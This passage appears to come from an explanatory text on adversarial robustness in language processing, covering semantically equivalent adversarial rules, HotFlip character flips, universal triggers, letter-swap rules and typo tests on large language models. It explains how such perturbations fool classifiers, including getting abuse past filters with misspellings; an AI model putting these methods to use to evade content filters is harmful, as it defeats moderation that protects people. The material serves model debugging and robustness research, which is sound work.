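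They suggest that the "colour" fault probably reflects an American bias in the data. The *Visual7W* questions are a subset of a larger collection, and *Visual Genome* (2016), which describes that collection, reports that 93% of the crowd workers contributed from the United States. This fits the explanation well, but a more direct test would be to count how often "colour" occurs in the training questions.

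The film-review results surprised Ribeiro and colleagues because replacing words that express no opinion changed the predictions, even next to words as strong as "terrible" or "excellent". In the published examples, both (movie → film) replacements changed the prediction from negative to positive, and both (film → movie) replacements changed it from positive to negative. "Film" seems to have raised the classifier's score and "movie" to have lowered it, perhaps because the favourable reviews in the training data used "film" more often. Four examples are weak evidence for this, but later work on a similar collection of reviews found many such associations.

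### Could experts have found the same bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues knew of no other automatic method that produced rules of this kind, so they compared their method with human experts. They recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Nie remarks that, strictly speaking, the experts for a task about meaning should have been linguistics students.

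Each participant worked on the photographs and the film reviews. *Supplementary Materials for ACL 2018 Paper* (2018) shows the two screens they used for the photographs. On the first, they could ask the model their own questions and compare the answers with the original predictions. On the second, they could write search-and-replace rules, optionally using part-of-speech tags, and immediately see how many mistakes each rule caused and on which examples. Ribeiro and colleagues asked them to cause as many mistakes as possible using only rules that preserved the meaning, and to submit their ten best rules. They told participants to expect each task to take about 15 minutes, though some took longer.

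The same participants then judged 20 SEARs for each task, one at a time, and accepted only those they considered meaning-preserving. Whenever a participant rejected a rule, the software recomputed the rest of the selection. Only the first ten accepted rules counted, so that no participant's SEARs could win just because there were more of them. The limit hardly mattered for the photographs, where participants accepted an average of 8.7 rules.

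| | Photographs | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions flipped by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Flipped by the SEARs they accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Flipped by both sets together | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Minutes spent writing rules | 16.9 | 12.9 |
| Minutes spent judging SEARs | 10.1 | 5.4 |

The accepted SEARs flipped 4.7 times as many predictions as the experts' rules for the photographs and 3.3 times as many for the film reviews. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as four, which is the average of the two, while the introduction gives it as "3 to 4 times", which is too low for the photographs.

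Adding the experts' rules to the SEARs still raised the total by 1.5 points for the photographs and 1.6 points for the film reviews, so the SEARs had missed about half of the predictions that the experts flipped.

Ribeiro and colleagues say the task was hard because participants had to think of replacements that would keep the meaning across many sentences and also guess where the model was weak. Participants also underused the tools. Only half tried a rule with part-of-speech tags for the photographs, and 36% did so for the film reviews.

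In both tasks, judging SEARs exposed about eight times as many mistakes per minute of a participant's time as writing rules did. This doesn't count computing time, which can be considerable. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues report that generating SEARs for a program that checks factual claims took about a day with 1,000 claims and more than two months with 9,999. The time rises steeply because each input can yield new candidate rules and each candidate has to be tried on the other inputs, so ten times as many inputs can mean a hundred times as many queries. Anyone repeating the work also has to deal with old software, because the installation instructions for *sears*, the code that Ribeiro and colleagues released, list library versions from around the time of their paper.

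Two features of the comparison make the exact ratios less certain. Participants judged for themselves whether their rules and the SEARs preserved the meaning, whereas at least ten other people had rated each single rewrite in the earlier experiment. The flips were also counted on the same validation data that the algorithm had searched for its rules. The experts worked with that data too, but the algorithm could test far more candidates on it and so had more chances to pick rules that happened to do well there. Counting flips on fresh questions would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat, but seems very unlikely to have closed one this large.

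### What the flip rate hides

The flip rate is the share of all originally correct predictions that a rule makes wrong. It is easy to confuse with the share of a rule's rewrites that succeed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of methods for explaining language models, use "success-rate" and flip rate as two names for the same number. They are different quantities:

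flip rate = (share of correct predictions whose input the rule changes) × (share of those changed inputs that flip).

Nie reports that this came up when his reading group discussed the rule (color → colour), which has a flip rate of 2.2%. Nobody in the group had counted how many questions contained the word "color". If only 2.2% did, the rule would have worked every time, but if 22% did, it would have worked one time in ten. The difference matters to a developer because a model that fails on every "colour" question can't handle the British spelling at all, while a model that fails on a tenth of them may only be getting wrong the questions it had barely got right before.

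The flip rate also ignores wrong predictions that become right. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a rule makes 30 of those answers wrong but corrects 25 of the 400 wrong ones. The flip rate is 5%, but accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.5%. Such corrections are likely with rules like (movie → film). If "film" makes the classifier more likely to predict a positive review, the rule will cause errors on some negative reviews but correct some positive reviews that were marked as negative. A rule and its reverse can both have a positive flip rate for the same reason, as (movie → film) and (film → movie) do. The flip rate therefore doesn't measure the fall in accuracy, but counting only the losses makes sense for debugging, since a prediction that depends on the choice between "film" and "movie" is unreliable whichever way it changes.

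The photograph model originally answered only 55.6% of the validation questions correctly, so flipping 14.2% of those correct answers affects about 8% of all its answers.

Finally, some flips may come from rewrites that change a question's meaning. The filter allows up to 10% of a rule's rewrites to fail the test of equivalence, but these can cause more than 10% of the flips. A rule could change 100 questions, preserving the meaning of 90 and turning 10 into nonsense. If the model fails on all 10 nonsensical questions and on 10 of the others, the developer learns nothing about the model from half of the 20 flips.

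### The rules on a different task

Thorne and colleagues accounted for this last problem in their measure. They tested six systems that receive a claim, search Wikipedia for evidence, and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They used three sets of SEARs. Ribeiro and colleagues had made the first for film reviews. Thorne and colleagues generated the other two from the best-performing system's predictions, one using a sample of 1,000 claims and the other using all 9,999.

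For comparison, they wrote 61 rules by hand after studying common patterns in the training claims. One turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X". They then inspected about 100 claims from each method and counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and met the requirements of the task. Their measure, potency, multiplies the share of correct claims by the average amount that the six systems fell short of a perfect score:

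| Source of the test claims | Correct claims | Average shortfall | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 89.5% | 63% | 57% |
| Original claims, unchanged | 97% | 45% | 43% |
| SEARs from 9,999 claims | 62.5% | 58% | 36% |
| SEARs from 1,000 claims | 55% | 54% | 30% |
| SEARs from film reviews | 50% | 47% | 24% |

The systems scored lower on claims changed by the SEARs than on the original claims. But so many of the changed claims were faulty that all three sets of rules scored below the unchanged claims on potency. The rules often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", which can make a true claim false. This matters far more for factual claims than for film reviews, where replacing "a" with "the" will rarely turn praise into criticism. The film-review rules were the least accurate of the three sets, although replacing "movie" with "film" still worked well.

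The result is a good reason not to run the algorithm without human review. It is weaker evidence against the method Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, in which a person reads the rules and discards the bad ones, because Thorne and colleagues don't describe that step. The comparison with hand-written rules is also uneven, because 42 of the 61 were designed to negate the claim and reverse its label. Most of the systems lost more accuracy on these negated claims than on the ones that kept their meaning. Part of the hand-written rules' lead therefore comes from testing whether a system notices a change in meaning, which SEARs are not meant to test.

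### Later rule finders

Madsen and colleagues class SEARs as a global explanation because they describe a model's general behaviour, not just a single prediction. They found little other research that tried to explain models by rules, which they attributed to the difficulty of the task. Most of the methods that followed were instead designed to find changes that would fool many models, or work on almost any text, without a new search each time.

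Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) cite SEARs as the inspiration for *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They measured how often an adversarial example made for one of 63 classifiers of different designs also fooled another. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best solutions so far, to pick a small group of models whose adversarial examples would fool most of the others. They averaged the outputs of six such models to form an ensemble and derived their rules from it.

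Each of their rules includes a class label as well as a replacement. For instance, a rule might replace "excellent" with "splendid" only in negative reviews. To find the rules, the algorithm tries replacing each word in the training texts with every permitted synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. For each replacement, it measures how far the ensemble's score for the correct label falls and how far its scores for the other labels rise. A rule's salience is this effect averaged over all the texts where the replacement is possible. An attacker can then change a new text by applying the most salient rules first, up to a limit on the number of words changed, without querying the model under attack.

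With up to 30% of the words replaced, the rules fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of news articles and 87.7% of film reviews, on average. An established attack that searched for the best replacements in each text separately reached 69.1% and 92.0%, but it needed about 176 queries per news article and 98 per review. The rules fooled BERT and its relatives, which had learned from large amounts of text before their training on the task, on only 33.0% of news articles and 58.3% of reviews.

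Yuan and colleagues also investigated why the replacements worked by measuring how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training data. Their results support the idea that "film" and "movie" carried unequal weight in the earlier experiment. In the film reviews, "toilet" scored 6.478 for negative and zero for positive, while "bathroom" had the reverse scores. A classifier trained on these reviews can learn to treat the two words differently, although they mean much the same. Rules based only on these associations, without using a model, still fooled the classifiers on 79.0% of the reviews and 39.6% of the news articles. Much of the problem therefore came from word associations in the training data, which models of quite different designs had learned.

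For debugging, these rules have drawbacks that SEARs do not. There are many more of them, and no person checks them. They also change several words at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. Taking synonyms from a dictionary also leads to mistakes. In the published examples, "President Bush" becomes "Chairman Bush" and the company Nortel Networks becomes "Nortel Web".

Universal triggers are fixed phrases that an attacker adds to any input, without replacing anything in it. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for triggers that read like natural English, because earlier ones, such as "zoning tapping fiennes", were easy to spot. Their best triggers reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 4%. But one of the phrases they found was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". A review that opens with those words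 is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that changes its prediction is not being oversensitive.

Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019), in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*, worked with letters instead of words. Each of their rules is a sequence of operations, and each operation finds a particular pair of letters and swaps them, deletes the second or inserts another letter after them. One operation adds an "a" after "il", which turns "film" into "filam". Another swaps "o" and "c", which turns "rock" into "rcok". The program applies the operations in order and stops after five changes to a text.

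No single operation fooled the classifier on more than 3% of the texts, mainly because most texts didn't contain the letters it acts on. Li and colleagues developed an evolutionary algorithm, CAURO, to find operations that work well together. In each round, it assembles random operations into rules and tries them on film reviews. It scores each operation on how often the rules containing it changed the classification, and separately on how often the operation altered a text at all. It then replaces the worst 20% on each score with new random operations. After 100 rounds, the best rule fooled the classifier on 38.67% of the reviews, compared with 9.29% for a rule found by random search. CAURO reached just over 20% against a second classifier.

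These percentages can't be compared with the flip rates of SEARs, because one CAURO rule contains up to 30 operations and can make up to five changes to a text, while a SEAR makes one. A list of 30 letter operations is also much less useful to a developer than knowing that the model fails on questions that begin with "Which". Li and colleagues had no equivalent of the semantic score. They capped changes at five and assumed readers would still understand the text.

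## How do character-level perturbations work, and how do they differ from rewrites?

A character-level perturbation replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps single characters. Li and colleagues found their perturbations by trying random operations and keeping the ones that worked. HotFlip, the white-box method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, calculates which character to change. HotFlip's main target was a classifier that builds every word from its letters. Its word replacements, which Ribeiro and colleagues compared with SEAs, were a side experiment.

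### How HotFlip chooses a character

Such a classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers with a 1 in the place for that character and a 0 in the place for every other character in the alphabet. In an alphabet of a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0). Replacing b with c moves the 1 from the second place to the third, which is the same as adding (0, −1, 1). A replacement is therefore a direction in the space of inputs, much like the direction in which Goodfellow and colleagues moved the pixels of an image. Ebrahimi and colleagues call a replacement a "flip", hence the name HotFlip, but a flip does not always change the classifier's prediction.

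The classifier's loss, J, measures how badly its prediction fits the correct label. The gradient contains one partial derivative for every place in every one-hot vector, including the places that hold a 0. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the number in that place grew. Replacing character a with character b raises the number for b and lowers the number for a, so

estimated rise in J = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾,

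where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the places for a and b at the position of the change. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every possible new character, and picks the largest.

Suppose a news item contains the word "mood", and the gradient gives these invented values:

| Replacement | Derivative for the new character | Derivative for the old character | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
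| mood → wood | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| mood → mooP | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| mood → moud | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The change to "moud" brings in a more harmful letter than the change to "mooP", but it also removes an "o" that was already raising the loss, so the net effect is smaller. The change to "wood" has the largest estimate, but HotFlip rejects it because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a change only if the new word was not in the vocabulary. A real word is more likely to change the sentence's meaning. HotFlip therefore chooses "mooP".

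The estimate can be wrong because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a replacement moves one number all the way from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. HotFlip uses the estimate anyway because it takes much less computation than measuring the loss exactly. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible replacements. Exact measurement would take a separate query for each, while one run of the classifier and one gradient computation give estimates for all of them.

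Inserting a character pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of replacements. To turn "past" into "pas!t", it replaces the "t" in the fourth place with "!" and puts "t" in the empty fifth place. Deletion shifts the later letters to the left. "Actor" becomes "actr" when "r" replaces "o" and the last place becomes empty.

The estimated rise for a chain is the sum of the rises for its replacements. Longer chains have more terms in this sum, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide it by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. √(2N) is the length of the chain's vector, because each replacement contributes one −1 and one +1. In the example, "mooP" scores 1.2/√2, or about 0.85. An insertion that needs two replacements with a total rise of 1.5 would score lower, at 1.5/√4 = 0.75.

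To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, as the paraphrase method does, but it extends a list of edits instead of a sentence. At each step, it keeps the best few altered texts, recomputes the gradient for each because earlier changes alter the effect of later ones, and adds one more change. It scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated rises in loss, each calculated on the text at that step. With ten texts in the beam and twenty changes, the search needs about 200 gradient computations. Checking every replacement exactly would take about 2.8 million queries.

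### The attack on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of short news items in four categories: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items. Before any attack, the classifier got 8.27% of the test items wrong. The search kept ten altered texts at each step and could change at most 10% of an item's characters.

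HotFlip succeeded 98.16% of the time when it used only replacements and any wrong category counted as a success. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, it could also insert and delete characters, and an attack succeeded only if the classifier reached a set confidence in the wrong category. When the required confidence was 0.5, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about ten in a 240-character item. Even when it was 0.9, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of the items. About 80% of the changes were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

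Changing one character was sometimes enough to change the classifier's label. The classifier labelled a report on the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as World with 57% confidence. When "mood" became "mooP" in the report's closing phrase, "in a mood of optimism", the label changed to Science and Technology with 95% confidence. Changing "opposition" to "oBposition" in a story about British politics changed its label from World to Business.

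As in the work on images, random changes were much less effective than chosen ones. *White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) counted the character replacements needed to change the output of a classifier that detects abusive comments. HotFlip needed 4.5 on average, while random replacement needed 56.

### Why one character can matter so much

People usually recognise a misspelt word by its resemblance to the correct one, but a model may be unable to do this because of how it turns words into numbers.

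A character-level model computes an embedding for any string of letters, whether or not the string is a word. Changing one letter can move that embedding close to the embedding of a different word. In the classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked, the nearest neighbours of "pas!t" were "pasturing" and "pasture". Those of "llps" (from "Alps") included "lips", and those of "taln" (from "talk") included "tall" and "tale". The published list includes only cases in which the original word was no longer among the nearest neighbours, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

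A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary. "Pas!t" has no entry, so the model replaces it with a general marker for unknown words and loses the word completely, whichever letter changed.

Large language models work with tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. A familiar word may be a single token, while its misspelling splits into several rarer ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, 2026) investigated whether this splitting explains the mistakes that follow a typo. Because typos also make the input longer in tokens, they compared typos with fillers such as "um", which add tokens but leave the other words whole.

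Across 4,160 examples, the degree of splitting was the best single predictor of whether a correct answer became wrong. A more controlled comparison gave mixed results. On 500 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 69.4% with the original text, 66.2% when neutral words made the problems as long as the misspelt versions, and 64.2% with keyboard slips. The two-point gap between the last two scores fits the explanation that splitting causes errors, but it is small. The model also scored 68.2% with swapped letters, which split the words just as much as keyboard slips did. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, the amount of splitting alone does not determine how much accuracy falls.

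The researchers also intervened inside the models. While a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much it draws on each other token. Fragments of misspelt words received a disproportionate share of attention. Imposing the attention pattern from the clean text made the answers worse, because the model then drew on tokens whose content was still damaged. When the researchers restored both the attention pattern and the tokens' content, three of the four models regained between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy. The fourth showed no reliable gain. Each test used only 100 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

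### Typos that nobody aimed at the model

HotFlip searches for the most damaging typo, but most misspellings are accidents. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested such errors on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. They did not use gradients or search for the most harmful errors.

Their program made artificial errors by swapping two neighbouring letters in a word ("noise" became "nosie"), replacing a letter with one from an adjacent key ("noide"), or scrambling all the letters in a word. For natural errors, they replaced correct words with people's misspellings from Wikipedia articles and language learners' writing, wherever they had them.

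The table gives the results for German in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between a system's translation and a human one:

| System | Clean text | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Adjacent keys | Scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN, which builds words from letters | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| char2char, which works only with letters | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
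| Nematus, which works with word fragments | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors did the least damage, but they also affected fewer words. Belinkov and Bisk had misspellings for only about 40% of the words in the German test text, while the program put a keyboard error into every word. Few people make that many errors, so the scores near zero are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in ordinary use. The natural errors are more worrying because they more than halved every system's score while leaving most words intact.

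The human errors also differed in kind from the artificial ones. In about 40 German examples that Belinkov and Bisk examined by hand, 34% were misspellings based on the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their program did not directly imitate either type. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used similar collections of human errors only for testing, on the grounds that they better represent the input a translation system receives in use.

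### Typos in large language models

Large language models might be expected to cope better with typos, because the vast amount of text they learned from includes people's typing mistakes. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with between 1 and 13 billion weights.

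The program MulTypo imitates typing errors in twelve languages. It can replace a character with a neighbour on the same keyboard row, insert an extra character, leave one out, or swap two adjacent characters typed with different hands. It picks longer words more often and avoids their first letters, where typists make few mistakes. It leaves numbers unchanged, whether written as digits or words, because a different number could change the correct answer. On average, English readers found the typos natural in 10 of 15 sentences, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout.

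Zhao and colleagues put typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. The effect depended heavily on the task. In natural language inference (entailment), the Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed with typos in 10% of the words, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even with typos in 70%. On school maths problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the highest typo rate, and the Gemma models' accuracy fell from about 48% to 33% with typos in 40% of the words.

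Zhao and colleagues think that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. Guessing may also explain part of the difference. The inference task has three possible answers, so a model could get a third of them right by guessing, whereas a guess at a maths problem is almost never right. Even so, one Gemma model's inference score fell from 55.8% with typos in 10% of the words to 43.2% with typos in 70%.

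The heavier rates are rare in ordinary typing, so the results at 10% are the most relevant. At that rate, each group of models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of its original score, averaged over all tasks. Larger models lost proportionally less in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in the Qwen family. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise found no clear link between size and resistance to typos, and on some benchmarks a few small models improved slightly.

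MulTypo's errors may also be easier for models to handle than real ones. With errors in 70% of the words, the same Gemma model solved 38.8% of the maths problems when the errors came from MulTypo, but only 16.4% when they came from Wikipedia's editing history. However, some of the Wikipedia edits substitute a word with a different meaning, which can change the problem, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model failed to handle a typo.

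Zhu and colleagues found larger losses when they altered one letter, or swapped two, in 10% of the words. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights:

| Task | Clean text | Adjacent keys | Swapped letters | Fillers such as "um" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 87.8% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
| Practical questions about everyday objects | 89.2% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 88.4% |
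| Choosing how a text continues | 86.3% | 69.3% | 70.8% | 87.3% |
| School maths problems | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |

Swapped letters did the most harm on maths in three of the four open models, but keyboard slips did more harm on the practical questions than on maths in three of the four. The maths failures came mainly from damaged numbers, which makes that loss harder to interpret, because a swap that turns 15 into 51 changes the problem.

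The more capable GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, averaged 90.8% over the four tasks on clean text and 81.5% on text with keyboard slips. When it reasoned at length before answering, its average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

Some of the small changes that altered BiDAF's answers appear to matter less to recent models. Starting a question with "So" or "And" changed 2% of BiDAF's correct answers to wrong ones, while fillers barely affected the scores in the table. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested open models on identifying what a user wants from a short request. Removing punctuation had a negligible effect on accuracy, but typos lowered it by between 1.3 and 26 points for the 28 better models, based on a single set of random errors. Individual answers can still change when overall accuracy is stable.

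### The two approaches point by point

| | HotFlip | Accidental typos | SEAs and SEARs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | White-box | Black-box | Black-box |
| Limit on the change | Number of characters, no existing words | Share of words altered | Same meaning |
| Reach | One text | Any text | One input for a SEA, many for a SEAR |
| In ordinary writing | The chosen change is rare | Common | Mostly common |
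| What a flip reveals | Sensitivity to the worst spelling | Sensitivity to typical misspellings | Sensitivity to a choice of wording |
| Usual aim | Attack | Measuring reliability | Debugging |

HotFlip needs gradients because of how it searches, not because it changes letters. Belinkov and Bisk changed letters without gradients, as did Li and colleagues with their letter rules, and HotFlip can also use gradients to replace whole words. A tester with only black-box access can still try letter changes, but will usually have to try many more.

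Rewrites often change more characters than character-level perturbations do. HotFlip's budget limits the number of character edits but doesn't ensure that people can still understand the text. Ribeiro and colleagues required rewrites to keep the same meaning and set no limit on the number of edits. Their automatic rewrites of questions about photographs took 6.2 character edits on average, while a budget of 10% would allow only two edits to a 23-character question such as "What color is the tray?"

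A HotFlip edit is specific to one text. There is no reason to expect "mooP" to fool the classifier in another article, and a developer who reads a hundred such examples may learn only that the classifier depends on exact spelling. A SEAR identifies a particular wording that causes errors and comes with a count of the answers it makes wrong. Li and colleagues showed that letter changes can also form general rules.

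The approaches also differ in how likely their changes are to occur by accident. People often mistype words, but they are very unlikely to make the exact mistake HotFlip selected from thousands of possibilities. In HotFlip's swap of "P" for "d", for example, the two letters are not near each other on a keyboard. HotFlip's success rate therefore describes the worst case, while tests with ordinary typos estimate how often a careless user will get a wrong answer. Ribeiro and colleagues contrast their bugs with attacks that deliberately scramble or misspell words. In their example about publicity, changing "What has been" to "What haL been" makes BiDAF give the same wrong answer as contracting it to "What's been". They consider the question with "haL" nonsensical, while any user might type "What's".

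The right repair also depends on the kind of change. A spelling corrector could catch "haL" before the question reaches the model, but it would leave "Which" unchanged because that word is spelled correctly. Even for misspellings, correction is only a partial fix. When Belinkov and Bisk put natural errors into German text, Google Translate's score fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and automatic spelling correction raised it only to 25.0. On Czech, correction lowered the score slightly.

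Whether the worst case matters depends on who is writing the input. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter can test many misspellings and needs only one to work, so HotFlip's high success rate is worrying for filters. When cooperative users are asking a service questions, a fault that appears whenever they write "Which" matters more than one that requires a capital "P" in the middle of a sentence.

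Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured both kinds of change on the same models. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions, and recorded how much accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49% | 0.38% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 9.32% | 5.66% |
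| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.49% | 0.88% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 7.54% | 0.49% |

Paraphrases harmed every model's accuracy less than typos did, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. GPT-4o also did not search for wording that would fool the model under test, which is how SEAs are found. The comparison is good evidence that typos reduce accuracy more than model-written paraphrases do when neither is selected to fool the model, but it does not show how many answers a thorough search could flip.

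### One-character edits that are also rewrites

Meaning-preserving rewrites can be as small as character-level perturbations, so the size of the edit does not distinguish the two. For example, (color → colour) and (? → ??) are both semantically equivalent adversarial rules (SEARs), and each adds only one character. Doubling the question mark flipped 202 of BiDAF's correct answers, a higher share than any other rule Ribeiro and colleagues published for that model.

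Another one-letter rule, (on → in), passed the automatic filter, but participants in the human review rejected it because it changes the meaning. The rule turns "What is on?", a question about a photograph that the model had answered with "Lights", into "What is in?". Ribeiro and colleagues explain that their semantic score does not penalise preposition changes enough.

HotFlip's ban on existing words would also exclude "in", as well as "colour" if that spelling were in the vocabulary. But if the training text contained only American spellings, neither "colour" nor "colojr" would be in the vocabulary, and HotFlip could produce either. A reader would still recognize "colour" as a spelling someone would choose and "colojr" as a mistake. A doubled question mark is informal but, like "colour", needs no correction.

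Readers have to correct most misspellings, often without effort, but the definition of a semantically equivalent adversary (SEA) does not require correct spelling. If people agree that "Which option best expkains" means the same as "Which option best explains", and the model's answer changes, the misspelt question is a SEA. Ribeiro and colleagues would exclude "What haL been the result of this publicity?" because they consider it nonsensical, but Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that readers can usually still infer the meaning when a few characters change.

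## Which changes keep the meaning, and how can that be checked?

Ribeiro et al. and Ebrahimi et al. disagree about which changes are more likely to alter a text's meaning. Ebrahimi et al. consider changes to whole words riskier than changes to characters. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the opinion, so a classifier should change its label.

Ribeiro and colleagues call a question beginning "What haL been" nonsensical. "HaL" isn't a word, but of the few words that fit between "What" and "been", only "has" and "had" differ from it by a single letter, and both give a question with the same answer. The altered question is therefore acceptable if readers only have to recover the meaning, but not if it must also be good English. Ribeiro and colleagues seem to have applied the stricter standard, since they also rejected "How color is tray?" as ungrammatical.

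### What readers made of the misspelt news

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their claim with crowd workers. They picked 600 news items that their classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each of four categories, and used HotFlip to alter half of them so that the classifier got all 300 wrong. At least three workers classified each item. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

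This is good evidence that the original labels still fit the altered items, but weaker evidence that the items kept their meaning, because choosing one of four topics requires much less than understanding every word. A reader who sees Chancellor Gordon Brown, the Labour Party and the Conservatives mentioned can choose "World" without understanding "oBposition". The workers also disagreed with the recorded label on about one clean item in eight, and that much error can easily hide a small loss of meaning.

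HotFlip also rejected any edit that produced a word in the classifier's vocabulary. This removed the edits most likely to change the meaning, so the readers saw mostly obvious misspellings. Ordinary typing has no such filter, and typing "not" for "now" changes only one letter but may reverse the meaning of the sentence. Even HotFlip's filter may allow some real words, because it checks the classifier's vocabulary rather than a dictionary. One published edit turns "ships" into "hips", perhaps because "hips" never appeared in the news items used for training.

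*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives the more useful condition that misspellings preserve meaning as long as human readers can correct them. "OBposition" clearly meets it. "Taln", another of HotFlip's edits, could be "talk", "tall" or "tale", so the reader has to rely on the rest of the sentence to correct it.

### Rules that people rejected, and some that they accepted

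Rewrites can fail too. Every rule that Ribeiro and colleagues showed to their 26 experts had already passed the 90% filter for meaning. The experts still accepted an average of only 8.69 of 20 rules for the photographs, compared with 17.32 of 20 for the film reviews.

These are some of the rejected rules for questions about photographs. VBP is the tag for present-tense verbs such as "are".

| Rejected rule | Original question | Changed question | Answer before and after |
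|---|---|---|---|
| on → in | What is on the background? | What is in the background? | A building → Mountains |
| VBP → is | Where are the water bottles? | Where is the water bottles? | Table → Vending machine |
| VBP → is | Where are the people gathered? | Where is the people gathered? | Living room → Kitchen |
| VERB on → VERB | What are the planes parked on? | What are the planes parked? | Concrete → Landing strip |

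Some of the rules deserve rejection more than others. Changing "on" to "in" arguably improves the question about the background, but it changes the meaning of "What is on?", and the experts had to accept or reject the rule as a whole. "Where is the water bottles?" is ungrammatical but easy to understand, much like the question with "haL". Someone learning English might well type it, so a developer who rejects the rule for its grammar misses a fault that real users could trigger.

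Some of the accepted rules change the literal meaning. At least 20 of the 26 experts accepted (is → was) for film reviews, which turns "Ray Charles is legendary" into a statement about the past. They also accepted (this → that), which can refer to a different film, and a rule that shortens "The dialog is atrocious" to "It is atrocious", which leaves out what is atrocious. None of these changes makes a favourable review unfavourable or the reverse. Ribeiro and colleagues had asked for rules that preserved meaning, but the experts evidently judged meaning by what mattered for the task.

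That probably helps explain why they accepted twice as many rules for the reviews. Almost every word in a short question about a photograph helps determine the answer, while many small changes to a film review leave its opinion intact. Ribeiro and colleagues also give a simpler reason, that the film-review rules contained fewer part-of-speech tags and were easier to judge.

Two texts can have the same meaning but different correct answers. A changed input is valid if people judge that the original's correct answer is still correct for it. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the task is to decide whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, and replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label.

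| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is → What's | Answering a question about a paragraph | Yes | Yes |
| is → was | Judging a film review | Not literally | Yes |
| why → wherefore | Dating a passage's English | Yes | No |
| good → bad | Judging a film review | No | No |

A model that changes its answer when "What is" becomes "What's" has made a mistake and is oversensitive. A model that changes its verdict on a review when "is" becomes "was" has also made a mistake, but calling it oversensitive assumes that only the reviewer's opinion counts as meaning. In the last two rows, the model is wrong if its answer stays the same.

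The distinction also limits how far the two groups' results can be compared. Readers of the misspelt news chose topics, which tested validity, while the people who rated Ribeiro and colleagues' single rewrites compared meanings. To find out whether "haL" or "What's" does more damage, the same people would have to answer the same question about both.

### How often do synonym attacks keep the meaning?

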